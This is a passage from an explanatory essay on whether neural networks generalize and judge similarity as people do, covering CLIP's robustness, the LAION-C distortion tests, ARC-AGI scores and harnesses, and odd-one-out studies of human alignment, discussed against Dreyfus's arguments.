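Taori's group examined 204 models, including some trained with methods meant to improve robustness. Few of these methods both lifted a network above the line and raised its accuracy under shift, and none did both by much. Taori's group and Miller's also found that training a network on a random subset of the same data lowered its accuracy but left it on the line. More data of the same kind would therefore move a network along the line but not above it.

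### How CLIP rose above the line

CLIP, the OpenAI network that did so well on shuffled tiles, was among the first models to score well above the line. It learned from 400 million pictures and the text that accompanied them on the web, whereas earlier image networks had mostly learned from pictures with category labels.

It consists of two networks, one that turns a picture into a representation and one that does the same for a text. The training program takes a batch of picture-text pairs and adjusts both networks so that matching pictures and texts get similar representations and mismatched ones get dissimilar representations. A batch of three pairs, for example, allows nine combinations, three matching and six mismatched. To classify a new picture, someone writes a short text for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and the program picks the category whose text has the representation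 most similar to the picture's.

According to Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, one version of CLIP scored 63.4 per cent on the original ImageNet test and 56.0 per cent on the re-collected one. The line predicts

1.11 × 63.4 − 20.2 = 50.2 per cent,

so this version's effective robustness was 56.0 − 50.2 = 5.8 points. It was far from immune to shift, since it scored only 44.1 per cent on ObjectNet.

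Language is one possible reason. Captions record which things people group together, so a network trained on them might learn human similarities that labels alone do not convey. Fang and colleagues tested this explanation and four others: the amount of data, the kind of pictures, the wording of the category texts, and the method of pulling matching pairs together.

One experiment used 463,622 ImageNet photographs whose original titles, descriptions and tags had been recovered from Flickr. One network learned to match the photographs to this text, and another of the same type learned from the ordinary category labels. Both followed roughly the same line, so learning from language did not make a network more robust when the pictures were the same.

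The researchers also tried to match CLIP's robustness without training on language. They pretrained a network on about 15 million varied photographs from Flickr, without captions, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million whose caption contained the name of exactly one ImageNet category, using that name as the label. The network scored 35.7 per cent on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 per cent under distribution shift. A CLIP model trained on the same collection with full captions scored 37.9 and 19.9 per cent. The two had similar effective robustness, and both had more than networks trained on ImageNet.

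Changing the category texts and using CLIP-like training methods on ImageNet made little difference either. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from the variety of its training pictures. Language helped indirectly, because pictures on the web already come with text, so nobody had to label 400 million of them by hand.

Developers can also lose the advantage when they fine-tune a pretrained network. Fang and colleagues cite a finding by Anders Andreassen and others that effective robustness falls almost steadily during fine-tuning.

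### Do new cases become familiar ones?

Variety might help simply because it makes the training data more likely to include pictures very like those in the tests. Drawings differ from the ImageNet photographs used to train some networks, but the web is full of drawings, so CLIP may have trained on ones similar to those in the tests.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues checked this in 2023 with LAION, a public collection of captioned pictures from the web. Using CLIP's representations to measure similarity, they found the picture in ImageNet's training set that was most similar to each drawing in ImageNet-Sketch. They then removed every LAION picture that was even more similar to the drawing, which took out 8.3 million of about 201 million pictures. A CLIP model trained on the rest recognized 44.8 per cent of the drawings, compared with 50.2 per cent for a model trained on all the pictures. The line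 predicts about 14 per cent for an ImageNet network with the same score on ordinary photographs. Close matches to the test drawings therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's lead.

But millions of other drawings remained in the training set. For a test sketch of a dog, the researchers had removed similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of other animals. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, a partly overlapping group, therefore removed the whole style. They trained a classifier to separate photographs from "renditions", such as drawings, paintings and clip art, and used it to extract 57 million photographs from LAION. They then trained CLIP on different sets of 57 million pictures each. The table gives CLIP's accuracy on test sets of photographs and of renditions, from which the researchers had removed any pictures of the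 other kind.

| Training pictures | Correct on photographs (%) | Correct on renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random selection from LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained none. The 2024 paper presents this as a challenge to the earlier one, but both results can be right. CLIP can apparently recognize a drawing of a dog without close matches in its training data if it has trained on many drawings of other things. But what it learned from photographs alone carried over only weakly to drawings. Still, models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same score.

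This is better than memorizing, but people handle new styles better. Someone who has never seen a mosaic can usually recognize a dog in one.

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, looked at the things shown instead of the style. They counted how often 4,029 concepts, mostly kinds of object, appeared in five large training collections, and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models that recognize or generate pictures. Performance rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

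accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of training pictures that show the concept)

If going from 100 to 1,000 pictures of a concept adds 10 points, the next 10 points take another 9,000 pictures and the 10 after that another 90,000. The pattern persisted in a model trained without the 50 million pictures most similar to the tests. In every collection, more than two thirds of the concepts were very rare.

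Udandarao and colleagues also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, though the gap seemed to shrink for larger models. Few people could name a wormsnake from a photograph either, so a low score on this test does not show that a network's similarities differ from ours. People and networks both must have come across a name before they can use it, though the number of examples they then need may differ.

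The neuroscientist Uri Hasson and his co-authors have argued that brains also succeed by sampling the world densely. On this view, the fact that a network does well only near its training examples is no objection to it, because the same is true of people, whose experience covers most of what they encounter. Dreyfus could accept part of this, but he thought that people's bodies determine which cases they meet early and often, so two dense samples might still cover different cases. Dense sampling also doesn't help when an event such as an oil shock changes the right answers for cases already sampled thoroughly.

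If Hasson is right, good performance is weaker evidence of human-like similarity judgments than it seems. A network that gives colour too much weight will still tell squares from circles if its training covered every colour. Its bias will show only when it is given a figure in a new colour. To find out whether a network generalizes as people do, researchers therefore need to test it on pictures that its training did not cover.

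### Unfamiliar distortions

Such pictures have become hard to find. Blur and noise were standard in older robustness tests, but they are common on the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, therefore invented six distortions that they thought would be rare even there:

- Mosaic: small pictures of similar colour replace the tiles of the original.
- Vertical lines: short coloured strokes replace the picture.
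- Glitched: strips of the picture shift sideways and the colours separate.
- Luminance checkerboard: neighbouring squares become much lighter or darker.
- Geometric shapes: hundreds of squares, circles and stars cover the picture.
- Stickers: small patches from other photographs cover it.

Each distortion had five levels of strength. Nineteen people saw each picture for two and a half seconds, then had two seconds to choose among 16 categories. They gave 11,400 answers in all. The researchers gave the same task to 58 vision models and two general-purpose models of the time, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would get about 6 per cent right.

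| | Average person | Best person on each distortion | ResNet-50 | GPT-4o | Best model overall (EVA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 28.0 | 42.8 | 48.8 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 18.8 | 45.4 | 53.6 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 20.8 | 65.1 | 70.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 23.4 | 80.1 | 97.2 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 21.2 | 54.2 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 7.0 | 36.5 | 53.4 |
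| All six | 47.0 | 55.2 | 19.9 | 54.1 | 67.5 |

A few years earlier, people had easily beaten networks on distorted pictures. The ResNet-50 still does badly on them, but the best model beats the average person by 20 points, which refutes the view that networks fail whenever a picture looks strange.

Most of the lead comes from the checkerboard, shapes and stickers, though. The best model is ten points ahead of the average person on vertical lines, but no better than the average person on the mosaic and glitched pictures. Partly covered pictures may also have been more familiar to some models than the researchers intended. They suggest that some models benefited from a training method that hides parts of each picture and has the network fill them in, which would help with recognizing pictures partly covered by stickers.

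At the highest level, the stickers hide about 92 per cent of the object. The researchers think that models which still name it probably use the scraps of background between the stickers. If water is visible, "boat" is a sensible guess. The guess counts as correct if the original photograph shows a boat, even though the network has not recognized one. It is using the same kind of cue that misled the labelling service about cows on a beach.

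Accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a network generalizes as people do, so Li and colleagues also compared mistakes. They used a measure called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two observers agree on a picture if both get it right or both get it wrong. If each is right 60 per cent of the time and their answers are independent, they will agree on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent of the pictures. κ measures agreement beyond this chance level, so if they agree on 70 per cent, κ = (0.70 − 0.52)/0.48, or about 0.38. When the models were compared with people, κ ranged up to about 0.45, much the same as for older networks. Li and colleagues concluded that vision models had become more accurate without becoming more human-like.

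That conclusion depends on how consistent people are with each other, which their experiment could not measure because only one person judged each picture. If κ between people were around 0.5, the best models would be nearly as consistent with people as people are with each other. The evidence about backgrounds is a better reason to think that the models used a different strategy.

The researchers also fine-tuned one network on more than 336,000 pictures with these distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2 to 93.6 per cent on vertical lines and from 24.6 to 67.4 per cent on stickers. The distorted pictures therefore contained much more usable information than people or the original network had used. But once a network has trained on examples of a distortion, a high score on it may only reflect that training, rather than an ability to handle new kinds of pictures.

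Two comparisons of human and network errors may not test web-trained models on new kinds of pictures. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compares the errors of 31 models, including several versions of CLIP, with people's errors on 14 sets of distorted pictures. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) uses about 83,000 human answers to examine which categories people and networks mistake for which. Two observers can be equally accurate even if one tends to mistake cats for dogs and the other dogs for cats, so these comparisons can reveal differences in perceived similarity that accuracy scores miss. Both papers use existing collections of pictures with distortions such as added noise and reduced contrast. These distortions were new to networks trained only on clean photographs, but the training data of a model trained on the web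 probably included many of them.

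## Can a pretrained network pick up a new pattern the way people do?

Pretraining gives designers a way around Dreyfus's dilemma and is the strongest reply to his argument. A network trained on billions of sentences and pictures learns an inductive bias, so it extends some patterns more readily than others even though nobody listed the permitted generalizations. Because people wrote the sentences and took the pictures, there is some reason to expect this bias to favour the rules that people would choose.

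Earlier training can change what a network learns from the same examples. The score used above, p × shape + q × colour, fits the red squares and blue circles whenever p and q add up to 1. Shape and colour always go together in these figures, so each training step changes p and q by the same amount. A network that starts from zero ends with p = q = 0.5, and the blue square scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which favours neither answer. If earlier pictures have left another network with p = 0.8 and q = 0, training adds 0.1 to each, and the blue square scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, a clear "yes".

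This is transfer by fine-tuning, which changes the connection strengths. A language model can also pick up a pattern from a few examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it, without any change to its connection strengths.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this second kind of learning in 2023, in an experiment that Millière (2024) describes in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*. They trained a standard transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on a stream of artificial tasks, each with its own small grammar for turning instructions into sequences of outputs. For example, "mip" might stand for a red dot, "mip tor" for three red dots and "gan" for a blue dot. Most people would conclude that "gan tor" means three blue dots, though the examples don't rule out other meanings. Because the grammar kept changing, the network couldn't rely on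 what "tor" had meant before and had to work out its meaning from the current examples. On new tasks it was about as accurate as people and made similar errors, although it had no built-in rules for combining words.

Dreyfus could reply that the researchers supplied the bias by choosing the grammars. They did, but through training on other tasks, without specifying the answers to the new ones. In general pretraining, researchers supply less of the bias, because most of the data were not written to teach a network anything.

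### Continue this sequence

The "continue this sequence" questions that the Dreyfus brothers mentioned suggest a way to test this. Nearly everyone continues 2, 4, 6 with 8. But the formula 2n + 5(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) also gives 2, 4 and 6, and its next number is 38.

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, consists of puzzles like this on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to make the same change to a new grid. In one example from ConceptARC, a simpler collection in the same format, each grid starts with several objects, and the change removes the top and bottom ones. An answer counts as correct only if every cell is right.

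Chollet wanted the puzzles to depend only on ideas he considered close to innate in people, such as objects, number and basic geometry. He also assumed that simple combinations of these ideas are better descriptions than complicated ones. Simplicity depends on the language of description, and Chollet chose a human one. A solver for which other rules were simpler would often give the wrong answer, so the puzzles are a fairly direct test of what Dreyfus doubted.

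Fine-tuning produced some of the early progress. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, report that the best program in a 2024 competition solved about 54 per cent of 100 unpublished puzzles. Its makers fine-tuned a language model, used many altered copies of the training puzzles, and applied test-time training, in which a model trains a little more on the examples in each new puzzle before answering it. The result does not show how much of the success came from pretraining.

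*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough comparison between a pretrained network and networks trained from scratch. It uses a program that generates new puzzles around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "count". Two networks trained from scratch on generated puzzles got 17.6 and 7.4 per cent of the answers right. Qwen3.5-27B, a pretrained language model with three examples of each puzzle in its prompt, got 63.5 per cent. It also worked through each puzzle at length before answering, so pretraining may not account for the whole difference. Pretraining is also not enough by itself, since the older pretrained model Qwen3-8B scored only 4.0 per cent, while Qwen3.5-9B, about the same size, scored 32.9.

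### Three versions and their scores

ARC Prize, the organization that runs the competitions, has released three versions of the test. Version 1 is Chollet's original. Version 2 has the same format, but its designers wanted fewer puzzles that near-trivial methods can solve (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). Version 3 consists of small games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the controls, the rules and what counts as winning.

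The human figures do not all measure the same thing. For version 1, LeGris and others collected attempts from about 1,700 people, who averaged 64 per cent on a public set of puzzles. The designers of version 2 tested people in person. For version 3, ARC Prize, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, describes tests with about 500 members of the public, who received $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed. ARC Prize says humans can solve all the games, but this does not mean each person solved every game they tried. OpenAI (2026), in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, puts the average tester's score at 48 per cent.

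That score is not a percentage of games won. For each level that a system completes, the scorers compare its number of actions with a typical number for people who completed the level:

score for a level = (human actions / system's actions)²

In an example from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people complete a level in 10 actions and a system takes 100, so the system scores 1 per cent. A system that completed every level with about 26 per cent more actions than people would score about 63 per cent.

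Scores on both newer versions have risen very quickly. On version 2, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0 per cent in May 2025. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-5.6 reached 92.5 per cent in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 reached 95.8 per cent in November. On version 3, the best score around its release in March 2026 was 0.50 per cent. The table gives percentages for three models from later that year.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3, Standard harness | Version 3, Provider Adapter harness |
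|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 98.5 | 95.0 | 62.7 | 99.9 |

A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models, and a model using it keeps only the notes it writes as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations so that the model can keep using them.

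The 99.9 per cent is therefore not a later improvement on the 62.7, and it isn't comparable with other models' scores on the Standard harness, though many people compared them. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had compared Astra's 99.9 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that Sol had already reached 38.3 per cent with similar settings and OpenAI's own harness. ARC Prize's table also lists 100 per cent for GPT-6.2 on version 3 without naming the harness. It lists 99.95 for GPT-6, so the GPT-6.2 score is probably an adapter score too.

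The adapter may be the fairer condition for a comparison with people, because a person playing a game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago without writing it down. With the adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

Version 2 is nevertheless closer to what Dreyfus had in mind. A player who tries a wrong rule in a game sees it fail and can try another, whereas several rules may fit all the examples in a grid puzzle, and the solver gets no later feedback to help choose between them. A score above 90 per cent on unpublished grid puzzles is therefore strong evidence that these models usually give the answer people consider reasonable.

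### Right answers from the wrong rules

A model could still reach that answer by a rule that no person would think of. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell et al., 2023) reported a large gap in accuracy between GPT-4 and people on ConceptARC. By 2025 the best model had closed that gap, so Beger and colleagues, including Mitchell, examined the rules behind the answers.

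Researchers gave 480 ConceptARC puzzles to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and asked each model to complete the grid and state the rule in words. They compared the results with answers and rules that an earlier study collected from people. They then sorted the rules into those that expressed the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that did not fit the examples.

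The models received the grids as numbers, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. In the puzzle about removing the top and bottom objects, Gemini proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In another puzzle, the intended answer was the colour in the middle. Claude found the numbers that occurred least often and chose the second smallest, which happened to be the right answer.

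A person who sees red and green has no reason to think that one is greater than the other, but a model that receives these colors as 2 and 3 can use the order of the numbers as readily as it can use the shapes. Goodman's "grue" raises the same problem, which is that the same examples can fit more than one generalization.

When o3 received the grids as text and could use moderate reasoning effort and run programs, it got 75.6 per cent of the puzzles right, compared with 73 per cent for people. But about 27 per cent of its correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The share was about the same for Gemini, but it was 19 per cent for Claude and 7 per cent for people.

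The human figure is uncertain because the researchers could not classify about 19 per cent of the rules that went with people's correct answers, which were unclear or missing. If all of these rules had been unintended, the human figure would have been 26 per cent, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, and the wording of the rules is further evidence of a difference. People's rules mentioned objects and shapes more often, while the models' rules mentioned cells, rows and numbers more often. People also saw coloured pictures instead of digits, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would use the digits' order if they saw digits.

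When the models were also given pictures, they made the opposite mistake. o3 stated the intended rule for 40 per cent of the puzzles but completed only 29.2 per cent of the grids correctly. Accuracy therefore understated how human-like the models' rules were with pictures and exaggerated it without them.

The rule a model states may not be the one it used. The researchers found that the grids matched the stated rules in over 90 per cent of the cases they examined. But the rules were not very stable. When each model tried 48 puzzles three times, its rule fell into the same class on all three attempts only a little more than half the time. Such a model may not have one settled way of interpreting a puzzle.

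Beger and colleagues did not test newer models. The closest thing to a repetition is a study by Mondorf and colleagues, including Beger. They used open models from 2025 and 2026, but examined the models' accuracy and internal activity instead of their stated rules. Each puzzle had ten test grids, because a rule that works by accident is unlikely to work ten times. Every model got all ten right on fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles.

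The best model solved all ten grids on more puzzles than it would have if its errors had been scattered at random (about 1 per cent), but on fewer than if it had either grasped each puzzle completely or missed it completely (about 63 per cent). This suggests that models often find a rule that works for some grids and not for others. They may also find the right rule but make a mistake in applying it, and a single wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong.

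Puzzles that involved the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, produced similar patterns of activity inside the models, even when their rules differed a great deal. The patterns matched these operations more closely than they matched the concepts the designers had used to group the puzzles. People can still recognize a grouping based on operations.

### How much computation it takes

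Astra's best run on the Standard harness cost about $26,000. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, and estimates that the energy a person's brain uses during a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. The scores for version 3 don't reflect these costs because, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, they count only a system's moves, not the computation between them.

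A person may see the pattern at a glance while a model works through thousands of possibilities. Dreyfus would have considered this difference important, because he thought experts usually respond without deliberating. But it gives less support to his argument about similarity. A system still has to pick the reasonable rule from those that fit, however many it examines, and he doubted that a network could do this.

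Astra's notes complicate the comparison further, because the model recorded positions, mechanisms and planned moves in a compact algebraic shorthand that it made up while playing. The cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus, who had long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, took this as vindication. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he adds that the key question is how robust the ability is, which nobody outside OpenAI yet knows. Dreyfus did not describe skilled action as following explicit rules, but he and his brother thought beginners start with them, and everyone is a beginner at an unfamiliar game. Similar numbers of moves don't settle whether people and models think about the games alike, and *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) notes that even similar sequences of moves would not prove that they had formed the same abstractions.

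### Practice and borrowed habits

Developers may also have prepared their models for this kind of puzzle. Versions 1 and 2 have public examples, and ConceptARC has been public since 2023. Beger and colleagues found preliminary signs that models had adapted to the usual way of writing the grids as numbers. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 gained less on a similar private test than on the official version 3 test. Anthropic built Opus 5 after the version 3 format became public and has not explained the improvement on the official test.

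Hand-built help can produce a high score that means little. Using a harness that people had written for one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on that game and 0 on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. This is what Dreyfus expected when a designer supplies the intelligence. General practice with puzzles is different, because it helps people on intelligence tests too, and a model that has practised still has to find a rule it was never given for each unpublished puzzle. But practice can also mislead a model. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes models mistaking a new environment for another game, and links this error to their training data. A human player might have the same first impression, but would probably drop it once the game behaved differently.

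A more basic objection concerns where the bias comes from. Pretraining data contain countless examples of people counting, sorting and continuing patterns, so a network may have learned from us what is reasonable. It also needs a great deal of such data. Millière notes that most language models take in vastly more words than a child does, so they have had far more preparation than a child before they learn from three examples.

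Some of the bias can come from sources other than people. ARC Prize lists a 2025 system called CompressARC that solved about 20 to 34 per cent of version 1 puzzles with no pretraining and no outside data. It solved only about 4 per cent of version 2 puzzles, far fewer than the pretrained models of 2026, so borrowing from people probably explains much of the pretrained models' success.

The best networks now usually give the human answer on these puzzles without having a body, which counts against Dreyfus's prediction even if their bias is borrowed. But the puzzles leave out much of what he cared about. ARC Prize describes the games as having fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals. In the grid puzzles, a solver never has to decide which similarity matters based on what someone wants, such as to quench their thirst, match paint or buy fuel.

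## Do networks now judge similarity as people do?

The puzzle scores show which answers a model reaches, but they measure similarity only indirectly. Psychologists have a more direct method, the odd-one-out task, in which they show someone three pictures and ask which is the most different. Given a red square, a blue square and a blue circle, a person who goes by shape will pick the circle, and a person who goes by colour will pick the red square. The two remaining pictures are the ones the person finds most alike. The task also avoids rating scales, which different people might use differently.

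A network can take the same test. Researchers calculate the similarity between its representations of each pair of pictures, and count the picture outside the most similar pair as the odd one out. They can also convert the similarities, S, into probabilities:

probability of choosing a and b as the pair = e^S(a,b) / (e^S(a,b) + e^S(a,c) + e^S(b,c))

If the similarities are 3, 1 and 1, the closest pair has a probability of 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7 + 2.7), or about 0.79. Each of the other pairs has a probability of about 0.11.

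Most of the human answers in these studies concern THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) describes 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people. People did not always agree on which of three objects was the odd one out. A candelabra is the obvious choice when the other two are a cat and a dog, but there may be no obvious choice among a knife, a table and a candelabra. If 60 per cent of people choose the table, the best possible prediction for that triplet will be right only 60 per cent of the time. Psychologists collected 25 answers for each of 1,000 triplets and estimated that even a perfect predictor would match only about 67 per cent of individual answers, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

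### What brings a network closer to people

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, used this task to find out what makes a network's similarity judgments more like people's. A network's accuracy on ImageNet was only weakly correlated (0.099) with how often it agreed with people on the odd one out. Networks with different architectures but the same training objective agreed with people about equally often, even when their ImageNet scores differed a lot. Making a network wider or deeper did not help. Among networks with the same architecture, agreement with people varied substantially with the training objective.

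The researchers then applied a linear transformation to each network's representations, which can give some features more weight and others less without retraining the network. In the example of squares and circles, this would be like changing the weights for shape and colour from 1 and 4 to 4 and 1. They chose the transformation that best fitted people's answers about some of the objects, and tested it on triplets of other objects. Networks trained on the largest and most varied collections now matched 60 to 61.5 per cent of the answers, about four fifths of the way from guessing to the ceiling. The same transformation also improved agreement with two groups of people who had done a different task, arranging pictures on a screen so that similar ones were close together.

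These networks therefore contained much of the information that people use, but weighted it differently. Goodman's critics had faced the same problem. They could say that some properties count for more than others but couldn't explain where the weights come from, whereas here the weights came from people.

The networks trained on pictures with text all matched people's judgments about equally well, though the number of pictures they had seen ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspected that still larger collections of the same kind would not close the remaining gap. On triplets where people could be expected to agree strongly, networks trained only on ImageNet still made many mistakes, while those with the most varied training made almost none. Networks generally did well with animals and food, but those trained on ImageNet did badly with sports equipment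 and royal objects, categories whose members are alike more in their use or associations than in their appearance.

### Training on human judgments

If the weights are what is missing, researchers could train a network directly on people's similarity judgments. However, *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* found that changing a representation to match those judgments as closely as possible could make it less useful for other tasks.

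Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, tried to get both benefits. They took a network trained on pictures with text and adjusted its representations to fit people's answers about pictures of the 1,854 objects in THINGS, including how divided people were. They then used this "teacher" network to extend those judgments to the much larger ImageNet collection. They sorted the ImageNet photographs into clusters using the teacher's representations, repeatedly drew two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and used the teacher's similarities to answer each new triplet. Finally, they fine-tuned several other networks to reproduce the teacher's answers, with a penalty for changing their connection strengths too much.

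To test the result, the researchers collected new odd-one-out answers about triplets from 473 people. Some triplets came from broadly different categories, some from within a single category, and some tested the boundary between categories. The table gives the percentage of triplets on which the networks chose the most popular human answer. The last column shows how often one person's answer matched the majority of the others.

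| | Networks before (%) | Networks after (%) | One person (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4 | 65.7–68.6 | 61.9 |
| Within one category | 46.0–62.9 | 58.9–62.9 | 65.9 |
| Category boundary | 70.4–93.7 | up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

The networks improved most on broadly different categories, where the weakest network had started barely above chance. In one of the original networks, lizards were close to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background. After the training, they were close to other animals.

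The networks had learned to predict the majority's choice, so they could score higher than one person without judging similarity in a more human way. If three people out of five choose the same picture, a network that also chooses it counts as right, while the other two people count as wrong.

The training also made the networks better at predicting when people hesitate. The researchers compared how long people took to answer with how close the network's three similarity scores were to a tie. For broadly different categories, the correlation was at most 0.18 before the training and about 0.5 afterwards. In a further test, when the trained network and a comparison network gave different answers, every person chose the trained network's answer more often.

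The same training usually helped with other tasks. When networks were given one labelled example of each category, the training improved accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons across ten collections of pictures. On a set of photographs that commonly mislead networks but not people, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Dreyfus would have expected something like this, since people had chosen the categories in these tests. The results do not show that learning human similarity judgments would also help a network predict something that has little to do with human categories, such as which gases react.

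Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested two of Google's general-purpose models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These did about as well as the better vision networks that hadn't had the special training, or slightly better, but substantially worse than the networks that had. Learning from a great deal of text was therefore not enough to make their answers match people's. Both models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

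### The same choice for different reasons

Asked to pick the odd one out of a dog, a cat and a candelabra, a person may choose the candelabra because the other two are animals. A network might make the same choice because the other two are furry. Given a lizard, a dog and a green leaf, the animal rule would leave out the leaf, while the fur rule would leave out the dog. In ordinary photographs, what a thing is usually correlates with how it looks, so a network can agree with people on many triplets and still follow a different rule.

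In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues tried to identify the standards by which people and a network judge similarity. They obtained 20 million odd-one-out choices from VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. A program then searched for a small set of dimensions that would explain these choices, and for another set that would explain 4.7 million human choices. Each object received a score on each dimension, and two objects counted as similar if they scored highly on the same dimensions. The program needed 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

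The totals were similar, but the dimensions differed greatly in content. Two experts judged that most of the human dimensions concerned what an object is or what it is for. More of the network's dimensions concerned appearance, such as being round, green or stringy, or mixed the two, such as "green and organic". Four other networks showed the same tendency. In a closer comparison, Mahner and colleagues found that many of the network's dimensions that looked easy to interpret only approximated the human ones. But VGG-16 is an old network with narrow training, so the difference may be smaller in networks trained on more varied data.

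The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and others criticized comparisons of this general kind in "Deep problems with neural network models of human vision" (2022). Muttenthaler and colleagues cite that paper as a revival of older arguments that networks lack essential ingredients of human intelligence. Even a supporter of network models has reason to be careful with a single score, because a network that relies on fur could still score well.

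The choice of pictures can also exaggerate a difference between people and machines. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes an experiment in which Shimon Ullman and others cropped or blurred photographs until most people no longer recognized the object. The "recognition gap" is the drop in the recognition rate after one small reduction. If 90 per cent of people recognize one crop and 20 per cent recognize the next, the gap is 0.7. The average gap on these crops was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for machine vision programs, and Ullman's group concluded that people use features the programs lack. But when other researchers selected crops by what a network could recognize, the network had a moderately large gap and people had a small one. The original difference therefore depended at least partly on selecting the crops by what people could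 recognize.

The odd-one-out formula is also limited because it gives every pair one fixed similarity. The odds of choosing one pair over another are therefore always e^(S₁ − S₂), whatever the remaining option is. But whether Tversky's subjects matched Austria with Sweden or with Hungary depended on the third option. Under a formula of this kind, changing that option could not change which of the two matches was more likely. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models do not account for context. The people who judged THINGS also had no purpose in mind, such as matching paint, so their answers cannot show whether a network would change its standard of similarity with the purpose, as Dreyfus thought it must.

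Dreyfus might have objected to the odd-one-out task altogether. His 2002 paper argues that, at the most basic level, people perceive similarity without comparing representations. They see an incomplete or unclear input directly as a deviation from the normal case, and already have a sense of what a better view would be like. Someone who glimpses a chair behind a door, for example, doesn't first compare it with remembered chairs. Sorting pictures is a more detached activity. But Dreyfus also wrote that a network must respond to the same similarities as people do to learn human skills, and the task tests part of that requirement.

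### Do people and networks make the same mistakes?

Another way to detect a difference in standards is to look at mistakes. Two observers who recognize objects in the same way should find the same pictures difficult. Researchers can check this with κ, the measure of error consistency from the tests with unfamiliar distortions. For example, two observers who are each right about 80 per cent of the pictures would agree on 68 per cent of them by chance, so if they actually agree on 84 per cent,

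κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

The measure ignores which wrong answers the observers give. If one mistakes a dog for a cat and the other mistakes it for a chair, they still count as agreeing.

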